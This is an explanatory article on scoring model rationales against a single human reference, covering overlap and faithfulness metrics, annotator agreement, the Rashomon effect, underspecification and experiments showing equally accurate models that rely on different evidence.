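# Many equally good explanations, and what that means for scoring rationales against one reference

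## What a rationale is and how it is scored

In machine learning, a rationale is the evidence or reasons a person or model gives for an answer. For example, a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative can also output the words in the review that point to that label. People who label reviews by hand can mark such words too. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human rationales and found three uses for them: extra training material, examples for teaching a model to explain itself, and a standard for scoring models' explanations.

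Scoring an explanation this way means treating one particular human rationale as correct. Researchers often call it the "gold" rationale, though "reference rationale" is more neutral. The method is sound if every answer has only one good reason, but many answers have several, so a model can lose marks for a good explanation that differs from the reference.

### Highlights, written explanations and chains of facts

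A highlight is a part of the input, usually some words or sentences. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a negative review that begins "this film is extraordinarily horrendous", in which a person might mark only the last two words. Highlights are easy to score, because a program only has to compare two sets of words, but they do not suit every label. If the task is to spot personal attacks in online comments, nobody can highlight why a harmless comment is harmless.

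Written explanations are free text, so they can include knowledge that the input leaves out. The best-known collection is e-SNLI, which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the annotator wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Annotators first had to highlight the words they considered essential, then write a sentence using at least half of them.

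A chain of facts sets out the steps that lead to an answer. In *Learning to Explain*, Jhamtani and Clark (2020) give the example of a question about what can cause a forest fire. The answer is static electricity, and the chain has two links: static electricity can cause sparks, and sparks can start a forest fire. They call a chain valid if a person would reasonably draw the conclusion from it. Their source dataset, QASC, had one gold chain per answer. They retrieved up to ten candidate chains for each answer, and crowdworkers judged an average of about 2.6 per question to be valid. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) uses a stricter format, in which each step links two things by a relation (Malfunkshun, is, a rock band), and includes three chains written by people for every question.

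### From training hints to a test standard

Researchers first used highlights in text classification to help train classifiers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used labelled film reviews. One of them marked the phrases in 1,800 reviews that indicated whether someone should see the film, between eight and nine per review on average. For each phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and they trained the classifier to be less confident in its label on the copy than on the original. Accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

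The marks did not have to be complete for that purpose. The guidelines told annotators, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Zaidan and colleagues regarded annotation as a noisy process that reflects a person's decision imperfectly and incompletely. Such marks can be useful as hints, but they would have to meet a higher standard to serve as an answer key.

Human highlights became an answer key on a large scale with *ERASER*, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled from seven existing datasets. They put the highlights into a common format and proposed metrics for all seven datasets. The inputs vary enormously in length, and the table gives their lengths in tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).

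| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia text | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
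| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a commonsense question | 28 |
| e-SNLI | How two sentences relate | 16 |

DeYoung and colleagues made the test data public partly because they considered it an open question which metrics are best. The models they tested are long out of date, but the metrics are still in use. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on explainable hate-speech detection commonly follows ERASER. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the benchmark's film-review and e-SNLI highlights to examine LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models.

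### Measuring overlap with a human rationale

Let $M$ be the set of tokens that the model marks and $H$ the set that the person marked. Precision is the share of the model's tokens that the person marked too, and recall is the share of the person's tokens that the model found. F1 combines them, and is high only if both are high:

$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

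Intersection over union (IoU) divides the tokens that both marked by the tokens that at least one of them marked:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

In the earlier example, "this film is extraordinarily horrendous", if the person marked the last two words and the model marked the last three, precision is 2/3 because two of the model's three words match the person's. Recall is 1 because the model marked both of the person's words. F1 is 0.80 and IoU is 0.67. If the model also marks "film", precision drops to 1/2, F1 to 0.67 and IoU to 0.50.

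For any one pair of sets, F1 and IoU can each be computed from the other, since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for locating false statements in model output, reports only F1 because of this relation, on the expectation that IoU would rank systems similarly.

ERASER's version of IoU adds a threshold. It counts a marked span as a match if its IoU with any of the human spans is more than 0.5, and then computes an F1 score from the number of matches. In the example, the three-word span gets full credit. The four-word span has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so it gets no credit, although its token F1 is still 0.67. The threshold can change which model looks better. On the film reviews, ERASER tested one architecture with and without training on human highlights. The version trained on them scored higher on thresholded IoU (0.124 against 0.012) but lower on token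 F1 (0.285 against 0.322).

Many explanation methods give every token a number for its importance instead of picking a set. One could cut the list at some value, but the choice of value would affect the result. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids that choice by sweeping the cut from the highest number to the lowest, recording precision and recall at each point, and taking the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a model ranks "horrendous" first, "film" second and "extraordinarily" third. Precision is 1 when the first human word turns up and 2/3 when the second does, so the area, computed as the average of those two values, is about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. The score that guessing earns varies widely between datasets: in ERASER's results, random importance numbers scored 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on CoS-E. An AUPRC of 0.606 on CoS-E is therefore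 barely better than chance, and that is what the model's attention weights reached there. (Attention weights are numbers that a model computes internally for how much to draw on each token.)

Written explanations need another kind of comparison. The catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists BLEU and ROUGE as the usual choices. Both count the words and short phrases that two texts share, so they don't measure whether a differently worded sentence makes the same point. In early work by Camburu and colleagues, the model's explanations had a BLEU score of 22.40 against two human explanations, and a third human explanation scored 22.51 against the same two, so by this measure the model wrote about as well as a person. But when the researchers read the explanations for 80 test pairs that the model had labelled correctly, they judged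 only about 35% of the explanations correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task and used human grading instead.

To score a rationale written as a chain of steps, Inoue and colleagues pair each step of the model's chain with at most one step of a human chain, rate the similarity of each pair between 0 and 1, and choose the pairing with the highest total. In their example, the model's chain has three steps, the human chain has five, and the paired steps have similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, which total 1.9. Dividing this total by the three model steps gives a precision of 0.63, and dividing it by the five human steps gives a recall of 0.38.

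### Plausibility and faithfulness

These scores all measure plausibility, which is how well a model's rationale agrees with what people give or accept as a reason. Faithfulness is how well a rationale reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind.

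Such explanations are easy to produce. A developer can train a separate text generator on human explanations and attach it to any classifier, and nothing ties its sentences to the classifier's workings. Highlights have the same problem, because a method can reach perfect IoU with human marks while the model relies on something outside them (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether the explanations that current language models write for their own answers are faithful, even though they often seem plausible. Similarly, according to *State over Tokens* (2025), the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers may be a valid route to the answer without being the computation that the model performed.

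Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human reference rationales do not help either, because they reflect people's ideas about how the model ought to decide, while a faithful explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. The DFKI catalogue allows comparison with a reference as a test of faithfulness only when researchers have built an artificial dataset so that just one rationale can determine the label, and not all such datasets achieve this. The catalogue warns that when the references are human annotations, a model may find valid rationales that no annotator gave.

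Plausibility is also ambiguous, because researchers can measure it either by asking people whether an explanation seems reasonable or by computing its overlap with annotations. *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) describes the second approach as cheaper and more common. The two measures can disagree, since people may accept a reason they would not have given themselves. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) therefore reports token F1 as "span agreement" and reserves "plausibility" for human judgements. Jin and colleagues also object to plausibility as a goal, because a system built to sound like a person will sound just as reasonable when it is wrong, which deprives users of a way to catch errors. They would prefer explanations that are more plausible when the decision is correct than when it is wrong.

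To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues edit the input and watch the model. Write $x_i$ for the input, $r_i$ for the rationale, $x_i \setminus r_i$ for the input without the rationale, and $m(\cdot)_j$ for the probability that the model assigns to $j$, the label it originally predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x_i)_j - m(x_i \setminus r_i)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x_i)_j - m(r_i)_j$$

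Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better. Some later work, including *Lost in Interpretation*, reverses the sufficiency scale so that higher is better. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the film review is negative. If it is 93% sure after reading only "extraordinarily horrendous", sufficiency is 0.02, which is excellent. If it is still 90% sure with those two words deleted, comprehensiveness is only 0.05, which is poor. The same rationale can get both scores because the reviewer also writes "I'm not going to waste any more words on it", which shows that the review is negative too.

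ERASER's results show that one method can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on faithfulness. On the film reviews, ERASER used the same classifier to compare attention weights with LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Attention weights agreed better with the human marks (AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a faithfulness metric (0.187 against 0.129). On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME led on both measures, so these results don't show a general trade-off. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness metrics can also conflict with one another and that they do not suit written explanations.

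Human rationales do not have to satisfy both formulas. DeYoung and colleagues state that a rationale should by definition be sufficient for the prediction but may not be comprehensive, and Wiegreffe and Marasović agree that a valid highlight need not be comprehensive. If a review contains the word "great" twice, a person who marks it once has given a good reason, but the model may have used the other occurrence. How much text people mark also depends heavily on their instructions. In ERASER's validation set of film reviews, the original annotations covered about 7% of the text. In a smaller set of 50 reviews, annotators told to mark all the evidence covered 19%.

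### Agreement between annotators

A model's overlap score means little unless we know how closely people match each other on the same texts. This human–human agreement can be measured as an F1 score between two annotators, but many papers instead use a statistic that corrects for chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance. Its formula is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how much each marks. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The correction for chance is large for highlights. Two people who each mark a random tenth of a text agree on 82% of its tokens on average, so an observed agreement of 91% yields a kappa of only 0.5.

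Krippendorff's alpha is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Alpha works with any number of annotators, allows missing annotations, and can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a complete mismatch.

DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for the human highlights in ERASER, which leaves room for people to differ.

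### Why a good rationale can miss the reference

A model's rationale may fail to match the reference because the rationale is bad, or for reasons unrelated to its quality. Those unrelated reasons come from three sources.

- **Different models.** Two models can be equally accurate and rely on different evidence. Many tests of faithfulness assume otherwise. Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out the assumption so that others could examine it: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
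- **Different sufficient parts of one input.** A text can contain several passages that would each secure the answer alone, as the film review does with its insult and its refusal to say more.
- **Different people.** Annotators who choose the same label can mark different words for it or argue for it differently. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers not to assume that one correct explanation always exists, and warn that a dataset with a single explanation can penalise a plausible one unfairly.

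## Why several explanations can be equally good: the theory

The idea that equally accurate models can rely on different evidence comes from statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. The main example is linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. An analyst who wants to use only five of 30 variables has about 140,000 subsets to choose from, and many of them usually fit almost as well as the best one. Breiman gives three such formulas with errors within 1% of each other. Only one variable appears in more than one formula, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which formula the analyst chooses.

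Other kinds of model show the effect too. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could also produce a very different decision tree with nearly the same accuracy.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the good models together, as a Rashomon set. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all linear formulas over certain variables. Let $L(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$, meaning its average error on data of the relevant kind, and let $f^*$ be the best model in the class. For a tolerance $\epsilon \geq 0$, the Rashomon set is

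$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

In practice nobody knows $f^*$, so Fisher and colleagues compare models with a benchmark instead, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses. Their set always contains the one defined above, because no benchmark from the class can perform better than $f^*$.

### An example with two nearly identical features

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and we want to predict how much energy a building uses for cooling. Call their readings $X_1$ and $X_2$, scale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. The outcome $Y$ is the average of the two readings plus unpredictable noise with variance 0.5. Consider the models that divide a total weight of one between the thermometers:

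$$f_w = wX_1 + (1-w)X_2$$

The prediction error is $Y - f_w = (\tfrac12 - w)(X_1 - X_2) + \text{noise}$. The readings hardly differ, since $X_1 - X_2$ has a variance of only $2(1-0.99) = 0.02$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$L(f_w) = 0.5 + 0.02\,(w - \tfrac12)^2$$

An even split gives the lowest loss, 0.5. Putting all the weight on one thermometer raises the loss by 1%, to 0.505. With a tolerance of 0.005, the Rashomon set contains every split from $w=0$ to $w=1$.

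A faithful explanation of the model with $w=1$ mentions only the first thermometer, and a faithful explanation of the model with $w=0$ mentions only the second. If a person had marked the first thermometer as the reason, the first explanation would get an F1 of 1 and the second an F1 of 0. If the two readings were always identical, the models would make the same prediction in every case that could occur. This is a counterexample to the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spelled out, that identical predictions imply identical reasoning.

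### Importance as a range

If good models can disagree this much about a feature, a single number for its importance will depend on which model the analyst happened to fit. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a range instead. They first define model reliance, which measures how much one model depends on a feature. To compute it, they scramble the feature, giving each case the value from another, randomly chosen case. The feature keeps its usual spread of values but no longer carries any information about the outcome. Then

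$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}$$

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of these values over the Rashomon set, from the lowest to the highest.

For linear models with squared error, Fisher and colleagues prove a formula for model reliance in terms of the weights and covariances. In the thermometer example it becomes

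$$MR(f_w) = 1 + \frac{2w\,(0.005 + 0.99w)}{0.5 + 0.02\,(w-\tfrac12)^2}$$

This equals 1 at $w=0$, 2 at the even split and 4.94 at $w=1$. The model class reliance of the first thermometer therefore ranges from 1.00 to 4.94, and by symmetry so does that of the second. A good model can rely heavily on either thermometer or not use it at all. If the lower end of the range were high, every good model would need the feature, and if the upper end were low, no good model would use it much.

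No good model can ignore both thermometers, though, because it has to get the temperature from at least one of them. Fisher and colleagues' definition of reliance also works for groups of features, and when we scramble the two thermometers' readings together, every model in the set has a reliance between 4.94 and 4.98.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they examined how much any model that predicts the score well could rely on race and sex. They concluded that these variables and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS, assuming that the class of models they studied included one that predicts the score well and relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

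### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) consider how a developer ends up with one model rather than another, which the definition of a Rashomon set leaves out. They start from the training pipeline, which takes in training data, selects a model from a class, and checks it on data from the same source that were held out of training. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform similarly on the held-out data. Incidental choices, such as the random starting weights, then determine which model the developer gets.

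Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe the Rashomon effect as "almost synonymous" with underspecification. The two differ in emphasis, since a Rashomon set concerns performance on data like the training data, while work on underspecification examines how the models behave on other data. Suppose someone moves the second thermometer to another room, so that the correlation falls to 0, and energy use still follows the average of the two readings. The even split keeps its loss of 0.5, but the loss of a model that uses only one thermometer rises from 0.505 to 1.0. This would have been hard to predict from the original test data, where the two losses differed by only 0.005.

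Teney and colleagues give an example from image recognition. Photographs of birds usually also show natural scenery, so a model can often get the label right from either the bird or the background. Ordinary test photographs may not show which one a model uses, but a photograph of a bird in a street will.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which using the wrong evidence improves a model's score on the training data. One system for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink may reflect something the doctors knew that the rest of the image doesn't show. If so, the most accurate model on those data has to use the ink, and retraining would reproduce the defect. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that used the right evidence would score as well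 as one that didn't, but training might not find it.

The distinction also matters when a model's rationale disagrees with a human one. If a developer retrains a classifier several times and every version ignores the words that people marked, other features probably predict the labels better in that data. If only some versions ignore those words, optimizing for accuracy alone did not determine whether the classifier would use them.

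### Several sufficient reasons for one prediction

One fixed model can also have several good reasons for one prediction. Logic gives a precise way to define them. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, consider a classifier $\kappa$, an input $x$, and a set $E$ of some of the feature values in $x$. The set is sufficient if every possible input that shares those values gets the same prediction:

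$$\text{for all } y: \quad y \text{ agrees with } E \ \Rightarrow\ \kappa(y) = \kappa(x)$$

A minimal sufficient explanation, which they call an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove anything from it. Their simplest example is a classifier that outputs 1 if A or B is 1.

| A | B | Prediction | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | {A=0, B=0} |
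| 0 | 1 | 1 | {B=1} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | {A=1} |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | {A=1} and {B=1} |

In the last row, the prediction has two explanations, A and B, with nothing in common. If the human reference is B and the explanation method returns A, both are correct about the model, but the overlap score is 0. If the method returns both, its precision is only 1/2.

This kind of sufficiency is stricter than the sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues, who delete the rest of the input and check the model's confidence once. With an abductive explanation, the prediction must stay the same whatever the rest of the input contains. A few words in a review often can't guarantee that, because another sentence could reverse the verdict. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, consider the size of strict explanations an important drawback and study a looser version,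 in which the prediction only has to hold with probability above some threshold $\delta$.

The choice of threshold can change the number of explanations. Suppose all four inputs to "A or B" are equally likely. The prediction is 1 in three cases out of four, so with a threshold of 0.7 the empty set qualifies as an explanation. With a threshold of 0.8, the last row again has two separate explanations.

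### How many sufficient reasons there can be

The number of minimal sufficient explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Cooper and Amgoud's construction has $n$ yes/no features, and the classifier outputs the last one, $f_n$. The features are constrained so that $f_n$ is 1 exactly when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ (half of $n$, rounded down) of the other features are 1. Inputs that break this rule cannot occur, so we ignore them when testing for sufficiency.

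When every feature of the input is 1, the value $f_n=1$ is sufficient, since the classifier uses only that feature. But any $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the other features are also sufficient, because together they force $f_n$ to be 1, and removing any feature from such a group makes it insufficient. Cooper and Amgoud give the total as the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$, the number of ways to choose half of $n$ items. However, the number of sets they list is $\binom{n-1}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} + 1$, which is about half as many (127 instead of 252 for ten features). This number still grows exponentially, reaching 92,379 explanations for 20 features.

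Cooper and Amgoud regard all but one of these as superfluous. They propose to discard an explanation if another sufficient one covers all the same inputs and some additional ones. The explanation $f_n=1$ covers every input that any of the others covers, and more, so it is the only one left.

This is a reasonable way to remove reasons that hold only because the features happen to be linked, but it can still leave several explanations. In "A or B", {A=1} covers an input that {B=1} does not, and vice versa, so both survive. Even more can survive when a classifier counts votes. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of $n$ independent features are 1. If all of them are 1, every group of $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ features is a minimal sufficient explanation, and no group covers all the inputs of another, so every group survives. With ten features, there are 252 such explanations.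 A film review with ten complaints would be similar if any five were enough for the model to call it negative.

The discarded explanations may also be worth keeping for some purposes. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a person who points to half of the other features has given a valid reason why $f_n$ must be 1. This is a good argument for the answer, even though it poorly describes what the classifier uses.

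### What the Rashomon set depends on

A task's Rashomon set depends on the tolerance, the data and the model class. The next table varies the tolerance and the data in the thermometer example. In all three cases, the best model is the even split, and its reliance on the first thermometer is 2.

| Correlation between the thermometers | Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Weight on the first thermometer | Model class reliance |
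|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0 to 1 | 1.00 to 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 1.31 to 3.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 1.79 to 2.21 |

With the smaller tolerance, no model in the set can ignore either thermometer. Whether "equally good" models can disagree completely therefore depends here on whether a 1% increase in loss counts as a tie. The set also depends on the model class. A more flexible class adds candidates, but if one of them beats the old best model, some models may no longer qualify. In the thermometer example, removing the requirement that the two weights sum to 1 leaves the best model unchanged, so the set can only grow. Reliance on the pair of thermometers then ranges from 4.66 to 5.22 instead of from 4.94 to 4.98.

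*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes computing the full set of good models as generally intractable for neural networks, and works with an "empirical" Rashomon set, which contains only the good models that particular training procedures reach. Such a sample can prove that two accurate models rely on different evidence, but not that all accurate models rely on the same evidence, because training may have missed the exceptions.

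The examples so far show that equally good explanations can exist, but not that they are common. A wide Rashomon set may matter little if training always ends up in the same part of it. In the thermometer example, a training method that penalises large weights would favour the even split, so repeated runs would produce similar models even though very different ones fit almost as well.

Researchers also disagree about where to expect the effect. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that it is stronger in the large neural networks used for images and language, which have many more ways to fit the data and often solve a task in ways that people would not. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that it may be weaker in those fields, because Rudin traces the effect to noise. Nobody can predict with certainty who will default on a loan,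 so many models do about equally well. There is no such uncertainty about the correct label for a photograph of a chair.

These positions can be reconciled because models can tie for several reasons, including noise and redundant evidence. For example, a film review's label can be beyond doubt while each of half a dozen phrases is enough to identify it. Experiments are needed to measure how much this redundancy affects trained language models.

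### Equally accurate models can still be wrong about the world

"Equally good" here means equally accurate on a certain kind of data. A model that recognises birds by the scenery can be as accurate on that data as one that uses the bird itself, but only the second has learned what the label means. D'Amour compares the problem to causal inference, where several causal models can fit the same observations. Averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer, and in D'Amour's view averaging the members of a Rashomon set also leaves the basic problem unsolved. D'Amour proposes stating more precisely what the model should do and building in knowledge of the subject.

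A human rationale can contribute such knowledge. If people mark the bird, they add information that the accuracy figures lack, and it is reasonable to prefer a model that agrees with them. But a low score then counts against the model rather than the explanation. If the model uses the scenery, a faithful explanation should point to the scenery, and one that pointed to the bird would score better while hiding the model's flaw.

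Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to any evaluation with one fixed correct explanation per input, because it rewards an explanation method for giving the same answer whichever model it is explaining. They argue that if two models make similar predictions through different mechanisms, a good evaluation should favour explanations that reveal the difference.

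Accepting explanations that are close to the reference only partly solves this problem. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines a set of acceptable explanations, each of which must be close to a ground-truth explanation and support a nearly optimal model. This definition allows variations on one reason, but it still requires a single true reason. The two explanations in "A or B" do not overlap, so if closeness is measured by overlap, a set centred on one will exclude the other.

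### Whether a large set is an opportunity or a problem

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a large Rashomon set is mostly good, because it gives people a choice. Their main argument is that a large set is likely to contain simple models. Suppose that every complex model has a simpler one within a small distance $\delta$, just as a shallow decision tree can approximate a deep one. If the set has room for many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$, each ball contains a simpler model, so the set contains at least as many simple, accurate models as balls.

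Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset on loan defaults. Seven types of model, including neural networks, reached accuracies between about 70% and 74%, and a decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%. Algorithms can now list all the good models in some simple classes, so a user can look for one that is fair or fits expert knowledge without losing accuracy. Their argument is mainly about noisy data in tables, so it is unclear how far it applies to text.

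*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats the same multiplicity as a problem for explanation. It argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, since another training run could have produced an equally valid model that works differently. The paper responds by constraining the set during training.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn the objection into a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and also check it in the proof assistant Lean. They ask for a ranking of features by importance that is faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it always puts one of any two features above the other. No ranking can have all three properties if two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, as the thermometer models with $w=1$ and $w=0$ do. A faithful ranking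 has to change from one model to the other, but a stable ranking has to stay the same, and a complete ranking cannot avoid the conflict by declaring a tie.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They average each feature's importance over many trained models, which would leave the two thermometers tied. Breiman had already suggested combining many models as one possible fix. Fisher and colleagues are less convinced, because many different combinations may also fit the data equally well.

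How serious the problem is depends on what someone wants to know. If an applicant asks why a bank's model rejected their loan application, an explanation of that model can be entirely correct even if other models would have used different evidence. If a researcher wants to know what predicts default in general, one model's explanation is not enough, and a range across models, such as model class reliance, is more informative. The applicant might also ask why the bank uses this model rather than an equally accurate one that would have approved the loan, and the bank then needs a reason other than accuracy.

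A developer with several equally accurate models could use the highlights in human rationales to choose the model that relies on the evidence people consider relevant. The developer would need grounds to prefer the highlighted reasons, but they would not have to be the only correct ones.

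## Experiments on equally accurate models, and on one model at a time

Researchers test whether ordinary training produces equally accurate models that rely on different evidence by training many models on the same data, keeping the ones that perform about equally well, and comparing their attributions. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Most of this work uses images or tables of numbers rather than text.

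### Changing one source of randomness at a time

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates three sources of randomness in training a neural network: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For each source, the researchers trained 100 networks that differed only in that source. They trained another 100 in which all three varied, as in normal training. They used a small network on three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and a 20-layer image network on two image datasets (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10).

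They kept the networks whose test accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best in the group, trying tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then took pairs of these networks that assigned the same class to the same input, listed each network's most important features (the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25%), and measured what share of one list also appeared in the other. Because the two lists are equally long, this share equals their F1 score.

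On the tabular datasets, attributions generally agreed least between networks with different starting weights, and agreed more between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. When all three varied, agreement was about as low as with different starting weights alone. The patterns were similar across the four attribution methods tested, so a fault in one method is unlikely to be the cause.

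The differences between the sources were smaller on images. The paper suggests that accidental overlap may be more likely on images because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. But two random selections of a tenth of the features share a tenth of their members on average, whether there are 20 features or 3,000. The type of network may also contribute, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect because the researchers never used the same type on both kinds of data.

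More good models did not mean more disagreement about the features. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed most. Good networks could also differ in their predictions. On CIFAR-10, up to about half of the test images received different labels from at least two of them.

### Policies that behave identically

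Gross, Betten and Spieker ran a stricter test in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), comparing models that made the same decisions throughout a task. The task was to pick up and deliver passengers in a simulated taxi without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation) and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, using different random seeds. Using a model checker, a program that works out every situation a policy can get into and how likely it is, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs.

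For each network, they ranked ten features by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the output, averaged over the training data. The 21 networks they list, out of 82, have nine different rankings. In all nine, the top feature is a flag for whether the run is over. The next three are always the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates, but their order varies. The listed networks therefore agree perfectly on which features are in the top four, but some pairs share only one of their top two. The list includes only networks that share their ranking with at least one other, so the remaining 61 may be more varied.

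Some of these differences could come from situations that the taxi can never reach. Gross and colleagues verified identical behaviour only in reachable situations, but they averaged the importance scores over the whole dataset, which also includes unreachable ones.

The networks behaved differently from one another when the task changed. The researchers tested five of them on tasks with more than five jobs. With seven jobs, one network always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one 18% of the time, and two never did. This is the kind of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. Gross and colleagues did not test whether the attributions predicted which networks would fail.

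### Explaining driving decisions

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) used 2,131 real driving scenes in which people had labelled the objects that mattered to the driver's decision. The researchers trained models to predict the car's action, such as steering left at low speed, from descriptions of the surrounding objects' positions and movements. They then used the models to identify the object that caused the action. Some models were boosted decision trees, which processed each object separately, and the others were graph neural networks, which processed the whole scene. All 100 tree models performed within 5% of the best tree model, and 32 of the 116 graph networks performed within 5% of the best graph network.

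To explain the models, they used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features according to their contributions. They ranked just over 40 features by SHAP score and measured the models' agreement on the whole ranking with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models produce the same ranking.

| Models | Mean W, all predictions | Mean W, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 boosted-tree models | 0.32 | 0.40 |
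| 32 graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Random rankings from $m$ models have an average W of $1/m$, which is 0.03 for 32 models and 0.01 for 100. The graph networks therefore agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, while the tree models agreed moderately. The higher values for correct predictions are harder to interpret because fewer models may be left to compare. If only two models get a scene right, random rankings average 0.5, and if only one does, W is 1 by definition. This might be why the graph networks' agreement reached 1.00 in at least one scene.

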